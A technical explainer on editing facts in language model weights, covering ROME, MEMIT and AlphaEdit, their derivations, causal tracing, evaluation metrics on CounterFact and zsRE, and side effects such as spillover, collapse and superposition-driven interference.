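# Side Effects of Editing Facts in Language Models

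## How a fact is edited in a model's weights, and how side effects are measured

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model uses its weights, the numbers set by training, to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word). Some of the facts in those weights go out of date, and others were wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to correct them is expensive, so an editing method computes a small change to a few weight matrices instead. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wrote the results of the American elections of 8 November 2022 into GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The edited model ranked the new answer above the old one on every edited prompt and on 94% of rewordings.

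Suppose someone edits a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". Three things can still go wrong. First, the model may still say the tower is in France, although a tower in Rome would be in Italy. Researchers call a change that should follow from an edit a ripple effect, and here the model has missed one. Second, the edit may change facts it gave no reason to change, such as moving the Louvre to Rome as well. This is called spillover. Third, the model may get worse at its general abilities, such as telling whether a film review is favorable or whether one sentence follows from another. Losing most of these abilities is called collapse, and a collapsed model often repeats one word endlessly.

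Much of the evidence on these side effects comes from locate-then-edit methods, which choose the layers thought to hold a fact and compute a small change to those layers' weight matrices. Later work builds on two of these methods. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes one fact into one layer, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) writes thousands of facts into several layers at once.

### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

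Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token of the text and passes it through a stack of layers, and in each layer two modules add something to that vector. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward module, which many papers call the MLP, works on one token's vector at a time:

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,h)$$

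Here $h$ is the token's vector after a normalization step. The matrix $W_{in}$ expands it, typically to four times its length, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The nonlinear function $\sigma$ suppresses many entries, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the original length.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted this arithmetic as a memory. Each row of the first matrix acts as a key that detects some pattern in the input. The stronger the match, the more of a corresponding value vector the layer adds to its output. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found a recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to military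 text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to text about television shows. Each layer's output combined many of these key-value memories. A typical input activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) interpreted the same matrices differently in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME. They defined a key as the whole vector that enters $W_{out}$ when the model reads a subject, and a value as the whole vector that $W_{out}$ returns for that key. Later work on editing uses the same definitions. On this view, the model holds the fact about the Eiffel Tower if the tower's key produces a value from which later layers can derive "Paris".

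Any matrix $W$ can serve as a store of keys and values. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values are the columns of $V$, then $W$ should make $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible. When there are more keys than entries in a key vector, the match is only approximate, and each stored value depends slightly on all the others.

### ROME

The first step in ROME is to choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues focused on the middle layers because of results from causal tracing, an experiment that adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores single activations. They edited layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of 28 in GPT-J.

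The key comes from the last token of the subject, here "Eiffel Tower", because by then the model has processed the whole name. The vector at that position also depends on the preceding text. To reduce this dependence, Meng and colleagues had the model generate twenty openings of five or ten tokens, put the subject after each, and averaged the twenty keys to get $k_\ast$. Without the openings, the combined editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

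Next, the method needs a value $v_\ast$ from which the later layers will produce "Rome". No formula gives this vector, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right)$$

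The first part falls as "Rome" becomes more probable after the prompt $p$, across the different openings $x_j$. The second part compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ on a prompt $p'$ of the form "The Eiffel Tower is a", and it grows if the model stops describing the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search runs for at most twenty steps and does not change the weights.

What remains is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_\ast$ for $k_\ast$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

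$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_\ast = v_\ast$$

ROME assumes that training has already brought $W$ to the best fit for the old keys and values, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Under that assumption the extra error on the old pairs is exactly $\|(W'-W)K\|^2$, the disturbance that the edit itself causes. The method of Lagrange multipliers, applied to the constrained problem, gives

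$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda\, k_\ast^T, \qquad C = KK^T$$

for some vector $\Lambda$. The requirement $W'k_\ast = v_\ast$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_\ast - Wk_\ast)\,(C^{-1}k_\ast)^T}{k_\ast^T C^{-1} k_\ast}$$

The column vector $v_\ast - Wk_\ast$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_\ast)^T$ determines which other keys receive part of that gap. The product of a column and a row is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one structure to work out from the weights alone which layer an editor has changed.

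The keys that a model stored in training are unknown, so $C$ must be estimated. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected the keys of 100,000 tokens of all kinds, not only names. They then computed the uncentered covariance of these keys, a table of the average product of each pair of key entries. The scale of $C$ does not matter because it cancels between the numerator and denominator.

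The released ROME code departed from this formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. The denominator $k_\ast^T C^{-1} k_\ast$ is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. This fits their observations that a few edits produced abnormally large updates, each capable of causing collapse, and that updates were orders of magnitude smaller once they used one key consistently. Results reported for ROME in 2022 and 2023 may therefore reflect the flawed code as well as the method.

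The method can edit a fact in only one direction at a time. The edit attaches a new value to the key for the Eiffel Tower. If a user asks for Rome's landmarks, the prompt never produces that key at the edited position. Meng and colleagues note that changing both a statement and its reverse requires two separate edits.

### MEMIT

ROME meets its constraint exactly, for one fact. MEMIT drops the constraint and treats the new facts as further terms in the same least-squares problem. Let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. The new matrix should minimize

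$$\|W'K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|W'K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W'$ vanishes, so $(W'K_0 - M_0)K_0^T + (W'K_1 - M_1)K_1^T = 0$. Write $W' = W + \Delta$ and subtract the condition that $W$ satisfied before the edit. The old values drop out, which is convenient because nobody knows them, and

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

Each column of $R$ is the difference between the wanted value and the current one, as in ROME. The matrix $C_0$ is again a covariance from Wikipedia text, now multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues used $\lambda = 15{,}000$ on GPT-J. Higher values preserved unedited facts and the fluency of the text better but made the edits less successful.

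For a single fact, MEMIT's change to one matrix is ROME's change multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_\ast^T C_0^{-1} k_\ast$. MEMIT's change therefore always falls short of the wanted value, and the disturbance to every other key shrinks in the same proportion. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods in one framework by giving the new facts a weight $\lambda_1$ and the old ones a weight $\lambda_2$. As $\lambda_1$ goes to infinity, the new facts become exact constraints, as in ROME. As $\lambda_2$ goes to infinity, the edit may use only directions in which the old keys have no component, as in AlphaEdit, a later method designed to leave existing knowledge untouched.

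MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, editing layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first searches, much as ROME does, for a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if placed at layer 8. Then the change to layer 3 covers one sixth of the distance to $z$, the change to layer 4 covers one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the next. Meng and colleagues also tested narrower ranges of layers and found that a wider spread improved both the success of the edits and the preservation of other facts.

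### How much of an edit leaks to another key

The ROME update changes the value of every key that is not exactly orthogonal to the row vector in the formula. For some other key $k'$, say that of the Louvre, the layer's output moves by

$$W'k' - Wk' = (v_\ast - Wk_\ast)\cdot\frac{k_\ast^T C^{-1} k'}{k_\ast^T C^{-1} k_\ast}$$

The fraction measures how much of the edit also applies to $k'$. It equals 1 for the edited key. If it were 0.3 for the Louvre, the layer would add 0.3 times the vector that changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome to the Louvre's value. Whether the model's answer about the Louvre then changes depends on the later layers and on how much more probable "Paris" was than other answers before the edit.

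A two-dimensional example illustrates what $C$ does, though real keys have thousands of entries. Let the edited key be $k_\ast = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $C$ first be the identity matrix, so that ordinary keys are equally strong in both directions. The denominator is then $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, so the leak to the key $(1, 0)$ is 0.6 and the leak to $(0, 1)$ is 0.8.

Now let $C = \text{diag}(9, 1)$, which means that keys from ordinary text have nine times as much squared length along the first direction as along the second. Then $C^{-1}k_\ast$ is about $(0.067, 0.8)$ and the denominator is $0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68$. The leak to $(1, 0)$ falls to about 0.10, and the leak to $(0, 1)$ rises to about 1.18. The edit now changes the output for a rare key along the second axis more than it changes the output for the edited key.

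The second solution is better by ROME's own measure, which squares each leak and weights it by how much ordinary text uses the direction. Its total is $9 \times 0.098^2 + 1.176^2 \approx 1.47$, compared with $9 \times 0.36 + 0.64 = 3.88$ for the shares 0.6 and 0.8. ROME reduces the disturbance in commonly used directions by moving it to rare ones. The keys of the Louvre and other Paris landmarks may well lie in such rare directions, since most tokens in Wikipedia are not landmark names, and the keys of similar subjects are likely to point the same way as the key being edited.

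*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives an interference coefficient between two keys that plays the same role. It is zero when the keys are orthogonal after whitening, a change of coordinates that turns $C$ into the identity. An edit without any side effect on stored facts would require all keys to be orthogonal in this sense. At most $d$ keys with $d$ entries each can be mutually orthogonal, so this is impossible in a layer that handles more than $d$ distinct subjects.

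### Batch, sequential and lifelong editing

Editors usually change more than one fact. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes batch editing, where the method computes many edits together from the original model, from sequential editing, where each edit starts from the model produced by the previous one. The two can be combined by applying batches of edits in sequence. Lifelong editing is sequential editing meant to continue for thousands of edits while preserving earlier edits and the model's general abilities.

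The leak formula shows why editing facts one at a time differs from editing them together. After a first ROME edit, key $k_1$ returns the intended value. A second edit, on key $k_2$, changes the value returned for $k_1$ by $k_2^T C^{-1} k_1 / k_2^T C^{-1} k_2$ times the change it makes to the value for $k_2$. The matrix $C$ is computed from Wikipedia text and doesn't include the first edit, so the calculation does not protect that edit. When MEMIT receives both facts in one batch, both keys enter $K_1$, and the solution balances the two edits.

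Experiments show a large difference between sequential and batch editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the model's answers about neighboring subjects got steadily worse as the edits accumulated. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 facts, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 when applied sequentially.

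Sequences of edits also complicate measurement. A tester can check each edit right after making it, or check all of them on the final model. Mazzia and colleagues call the first result the success rate and the second the success retain rate. They separate the two because a method may write every fact correctly but lose most of them by the end of the sequence.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

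Nearly every paper on editing reports three scores. Mazzia and colleagues define them for an edit after which the model $f_e$ should answer the prompt $x_e$ with $y_e$. Reliability is the share of edits for which $f_e(x_e) = y_e$. Generalization is the share of prompts in a neighborhood $N(x_e)$ of equivalent wordings that also yield $y_e$. Locality is the share of prompts outside that neighborhood on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. Other papers call reliability "efficacy," generalization the "paraphrase score," and locality "specificity" or the "neighborhood score."

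These definitions don't account for ripple effects. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the question "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" should yield "Italy". But the definitions make "Rome" the correct answer if the question counts as an equivalent wording, and "France" if it does not. A method can therefore score 100% on all three measures even if the edited model says that the tower is in Rome and also that it is in France.

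Two datasets supply most of the prompts. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older collection of questions with true answers. Meng and colleagues used a version with 10,000 records, each containing a fact, a rewording of it, and an unrelated fact drawn at random to test locality. They found the locality test insensitive, because an edit is most likely to disturb subjects close to the edited one. For instance, plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL lowered the zsRE locality score only from 24.2% to 23.2%.

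The CounterFact dataset tests whether an edit also changes the model's answers about nearby subjects. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false statement that the model initially considers unlikely, so an edit can't succeed just because the model would have given that answer anyway. One record changes the football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. The reworded prompts often put an unrelated sentence before the question. The locality prompts ask about other subjects that share the old answer, in this case other linebackers. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, they would ask about places such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The unedited model scored 78.1% on the locality prompts, compared with 40.4% after the same fine-tuning method and 75.4% after ROME.

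Such spillover is easy to see in generated text. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. When they made the edit with KE or MEND, the model's text also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. When they used their own method, ROME, Millikan's field did not change.

### Two ways of scoring

Under the usual scoring for CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Locality is scored by the reverse comparison, so for the Louvre, "Paris" should remain more probable than "Rome". The usual scoring for zsRE is stricter and counts an answer only if it is the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL has a reliability of 22.2% on both datasets, but the figure measures different things. On zsRE it is the share of true facts that the model already gets right, and on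 CounterFact it is the share of cases in which the false answer is already more probable than the true one.

Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 edits from each dataset to GPT-J, in one batch with MEMIT and one after another with ROME:

| Model, after 10,000 edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CounterFact, likelier of two answers** | | | |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
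| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| **zsRE, top prediction** | | | |
| GPT-J, unedited | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

ROME's three results on CounterFact, including those for edits and neighboring facts, are all close to 50%, the score expected from random guessing between two answers. This suggests that the model no longer distinguishes the answers at all. The damage is clearer on zsRE, where locality is 0.9%. The two datasets also contain different facts, so the gap between their results does not come from the scoring alone.

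The locality score is the share of prompts about neighboring subjects on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. Some papers also report the average margin between the two probabilities. After single ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, the right answer was more probable on 75.4% of the locality prompts, but the average margin was only 4.2 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues applied 5,000 edits in sequence to GPT-J with their corrected code. The edits held, with a reliability of 97.9%. The right answer was still more probable on 59.5% of the prompts about neighboring subjects, but the average margin was only 0.16 percentage points. A model can therefore score near 60% on locality even when the right answer is, on average, barely more probable than the edit's new one. The score also misses errors that involve a third answer. If the edit's new answer is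 "Rome", a model that now places the Louvre in London still passes as long as "Paris" is more probable than "Rome".

Scores on single answers also miss damage to longer text, so the CounterFact records include prompts that invite the model to write freely about the subject. Meng and colleagues score this text for fluency, a measure of entropy that drops when the text repeats itself, and consistency, the similarity of its vocabulary to that of reference articles. Reading the text reveals further effects. After a ROME edit that changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that Loch Lomond surrounded the island, so the model had drawn at least one consequence of the edit without being prompted for it. After an edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence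 drift, and the three standard scores do not detect it.

The measures diverged most for GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 CounterFact facts. Reliability reached 99.4%, slightly above MEMIT's, but fluency fell from 622 to 294. Meng and colleagues describe the result as a complete failure of generation.

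## The view that facts are stored separately and better methods will remove the damage

The side effects of an edit could come from how a model stores facts or from how the editor calculates the change. If each fact has its own place in the model, an edit harms other facts only because the calculation was poor, and a better calculation would do less harm. Work by several groups supports this view, but each claims only part of it. Meng and colleagues, who introduced ROME, argued that facts in GPT models correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, traced the damage to the objective that earlier editing methods minimize and proposed a different one.

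The facts in a layer all share one weight matrix. They count as separate if their keys point in different enough directions that an editor can change the value for one key without changing the values for the others.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing to look for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. This method runs the model in three ways on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

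1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter records its vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
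3. In the restored run, the model receives the same noisy input, but the experimenter resets the vector at one token and one layer to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

The total effect is the drop in the answer's probability from the clean run to the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the restored vector is the rise in that probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. If the two effects are nearly equal, that single vector carries almost all the information that the noise destroyed.

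Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large indirect effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. More surprisingly, a second group of vectors in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, was also influential. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48, so restoring one vector recovered nearly half of the lost probability. The exact height of this peak is uncertain because figures in an appendix to the paper imply a gain of only about 6.5 points.

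Restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention module had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighboring layers at a time. The effect at the last token of the subject peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward modules but only 1.6 points for attention.

In a further test, they restored a vector while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as before. This suggests that the early vectors influence the answer mainly through the feed-forward modules above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce a similar difference.

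Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward modules in the middle layers read the subject's name and add its properties to the vector, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. "Localized" therefore refers to a kind of module, a range of layers and a position in the text. It does not mean that each fact has its own layer, since Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well.

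The pattern does not hold for every prompt. When the model named the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar overall to those of GPT-2 XL, though attention in the first layers played a larger part.

### Early evidence from editing

Causal tracing shows which activations affect an answer, but it does not show that particular weights store the fact. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test whether they do. If the middle layers act as a key-value store, writing one new pair into one of them should change the fact wherever it comes up and leave other facts unchanged. On their project page, they stress that "uttering words by rote is different from knowing a fact", since knowledge carries over to other contexts.

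They tested the edit at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalization peaked at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. They took this agreement as confirmation, but Hase and colleagues later showed that traced locations are not necessarily the best ones to edit, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes.

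Single edits with ROME had small side effects on neighboring facts. On CounterFact, they lowered locality by less than three points in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J carried the new answer over to 96.6% of rewordings, close to ROME's 99.1%, but it reduced locality to 10.3%. The two methods wrote the same facts into the same model with very different amounts of spillover, as one would expect if the damage comes from the method.

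ROME did have a drawback that these scores did not show. Fifteen volunteers compared its text with the output of a more cautious form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

MEMIT extended the argument from one fact to thousands. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in a single batch, nearly all the edits succeeded, and locality fell by about ten points. Results on GPT-NeoX were similar, with a reliability of 97.2% and a drop in locality from 81.6% to 70.8%. Earlier methods had failed at far fewer edits. ROME, applied one fact at a time, began to degrade at 32.

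They also tested whether different kinds of facts interfere with each other. They edited batches of up to 700 facts that mixed two relations, and the scores stayed close to the average of the two relations' separate scores. If one kind of fact made the other harder to store, the mixed batches should have scored lower. But some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays.

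These experiments date from 2022, and the models are small by current standards. Meng and colleagues wrote that their experience made them optimistic that "further improvements to our understanding of network internals" would lead to more practical ways to edit models, but they did not claim that the side effects would disappear.

### AlphaEdit and the unused directions

ROME and MEMIT both try to keep the old values while storing new ones, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes them as two versions of this objective. Fang and colleagues argue that the damage starts because earlier methods give the new facts too much weight, so each edit slightly disturbs the old ones. In their view, these disturbances add up over a long sequence of edits until the model's internal vectors no longer resemble the original ones and its text becomes incoherent.

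AlphaEdit avoids the trade-off by restricting the update to directions that ordinary keys do not use. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys collected from ordinary text. After an update $\Delta$, the layer's outputs for these keys are

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta K_0$$

so they stay the same exactly when $\Delta K_0 = 0$. To guarantee this, take the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ whose eigenvalue is zero. For any such eigenvector $u$,

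$$0 = u^T K_0 K_0^T u = \|K_0^T u\|^2$$

which means that $u$ is orthogonal to every key in $K_0$. Put these eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and let $P = \hat U \hat U^T$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps only the part that lies in the unused directions, so $PK_0 = 0$. If the editor now applies $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0$$

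whatever $\Delta$ is. The set of unused directions is called the null space of the keys.

Since the projection already protects the old values, Fang and colleagues drop the term for them from the objective. They choose $\Delta$ to minimize

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - M_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $M_1$ are the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits. With $R = M_1 - WK_1$ as in MEMIT, the solution is

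$$\Delta P = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

For a first edit with a single key $k_\ast$, this simplifies to

$$\Delta P = \frac{(v_\ast - Wk_\ast)\,(Pk_\ast)^T}{1 + k_\ast^T P k_\ast}$$

MEMIT's update for a single fact has the same form, with $C_0^{-1}$ in place of $P$. The inverse covariance reduces the change along each direction according to how heavily ordinary text uses it, while the projection removes the change completely along some directions and does not reduce it along the rest. A projected edit therefore works only if a large enough part of the subject's key lies in the unused directions. If there are $q$ unused directions, the layer can exactly match arbitrary new values for at most $q$ keys.

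In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, protecting the common direction increases the disturbance to a rare key. Ordinary keys had nine times as much squared length along the first direction as along the second, and the edited key was $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the editor treats only the second direction as unused, the edit doesn't change the output for the key $(1, 0)$, whereas ROME changed it by about 0.10 times as much as the output for the edited key. For the rare key $(0, 1)$, the change rises from about 1.18 times the edited key's change to 1.25 times.

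### The threshold

In practice, the keys of a real model use every direction at least slightly, so $K_0K_0^T$ has almost no eigenvalues that are exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most $10^{-2}$ as unused. This turns the exact guarantee into an approximate one:

$$\|\Delta P K_0\|^2 \le 0.01\,\|\Delta P\|^2$$

The outputs for ordinary keys now change a little, and they may change more as the update gets larger. A higher threshold would leave more room for new facts but protect the old ones less. The threshold value also depends on the scale of the keys, because doubling every key would multiply all the eigenvalues by four.

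The guarantee also depends on which keys the editor has collected. The sample of 100,000 keys from Wikipedia may contain few that resemble the key of a particular landmark or athlete. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by using a tenth as many keys. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, reliability fell only from 98.9% to 95.2%, but locality fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The same edits to the same model thus caused more spillover when the estimate of what to protect was poorer.

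### Reported gains

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in each of three models, in successive batches of 100. On CounterFact they obtained these scores:

| After 2,000 edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 (8B)** | | | | |
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 635 |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 437 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 622 |
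| **GPT-J** | | | | |
| Unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% | 622 |
| MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% | 546 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% | 619 |
| **GPT-2 XL** | | | | |
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.3% | 78.5% | 627 |
| MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% | 477 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% | 598 |

AlphaEdit improved on MEMIT most on Llama 3, where MEMIT had largely failed, but it still lowered locality there by more than 21 points. This shows that protecting ordinary text is not enough to protect the neighbors of an edited subject. The result is consistent with the derivation, which protects only the sampled keys. Results were also weaker on phi-1.5, a smaller model, where AlphaEdit reached a reliability of 70.8%.

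Fang and colleagues tested the edited Llama 3's general abilities on six tasks, including sentiment classification, grammatical judgment and MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects. Scores stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were falling toward zero by 2,000 edits with the other methods.

According to the abstract, the projection also raised the performance of most other locate-then-edit methods by an average of 36.7%, with one extra line of code. It added almost no computing time, because $P$ does not depend on the facts being edited and the editor computes it only once.

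### What the view predicts

The prediction concerns spillover and collapse more than missed ripple effects. A projection limits which outputs an update can change, but it does not determine what else should change when a fact does. Fang and colleagues also tested edited models on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining an edited fact with others. GPT-J scored 5.0 after AlphaEdit and 3.4 after MEMIT, so AlphaEdit's added protection barely helped.

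If this view is right, the damage from spillover and collapse will shrink toward zero as editors compute the update better, without any change to what the model stores. A more complete sample of keys should reduce the harm to neighboring facts, and a better treatment of earlier edits should allow more sequential edits before the model collapses. One method's failure does not refute the view. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit breaks down after about 2,000 sequential edits, and they responded with another improvement to the calculation, a sequential update that gives the same result as batch editing. The view would be doubtful if substantial damage remained even after an editor had accurately protected the relevant keys.

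## The view that facts share weights with everything else the model does

On a second view, editing one fact will always do some damage to others, however carefully an editor protects them, because the facts are not stored separately enough. A layer stores more facts than its key vectors have dimensions, so the keys overlap, and a change to the shared matrix must alter the output for some of them. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, attribute the fragility of editing to "the entangled, compressed nature of factual storage".

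Part of this claim follows from linear algebra. If the stored keys together span every direction a key can take, any edit must change the value of some stored key. But the change could be too small to affect an answer, so supporting the view also requires evidence about how much the keys overlap.

### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and each feature is assumed to have its own direction. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more than $n$ features if their directions overlap slightly.

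Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. One of them had to compress five features $f$ into two numbers $x$ and then recover them:

$$x = Af, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(A^T x + b)$$

The network used the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. When all five features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

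The pentagon works because the features are rare. Suppose the five directions have length 1. If one feature is active at strength 1, $A^Tx$ is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a small negative bias $b$ removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbors are active together, each comes out at only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them comes out at 0.62. If each feature is active independently 10% of the time, any given pair is active together in only 1% of inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that in larger networks, too, this kind of interference hardly matters when features are sufficiently rare and uncorrelated.

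Facts about different subjects rarely come up together. Few texts mention both the Eiffel Tower and Percy Snow, for example, so a model's keys for them could overlap with little effect on its predictions. When an edit adds a vector for one key after training, every key that overlaps with it receives a share of that vector, and the later layers have not been trained to filter that share out.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models. In their toy model, the squared overlap between features is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so larger models should have less interference, but still some.

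### Overlap between the keys of facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues applied this idea to editing in *Knowledge in Superposition*. They extended the ROME update from one edit to a sequence. Let $p(k_i, k')$ be the share of edit $i$ that leaks to another key $k'$, and let $\delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$ be the change that edit $i$ makes to its own value. After $n$ edits, the value for an unedited key $k'$ has moved by

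$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k')\,\delta_i$$

A fact edited at step $j$ is disturbed only by later edits, so the earliest edits accumulate the most disturbance. Since no $\delta_i$ is zero, Hu and colleagues conclude that lifelong editing would be lossless only if every $p$ were zero, the same condition as for a single edit. The terms could cancel, but nothing in the method makes them do so.

Hu and colleagues also state that the interference grows linearly and without limit, which would happen if the disturbances all pointed the same way. Disturbances in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the sum of $n$ of them grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so whitened keys pointing in random directions would typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{16384}$, or about 0.8%. After 100 edits of equal size in unrelated directions, the value for another fact would have moved only about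 8% as far as one edit moves the value it targets. Yet ROME began to degrade after 32 edits in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. Chance overlap is too small to explain this, so either some overlaps are much stronger, or the disturbances tend to point the same way, or the damage has another cause, such as the flaw in the released code.

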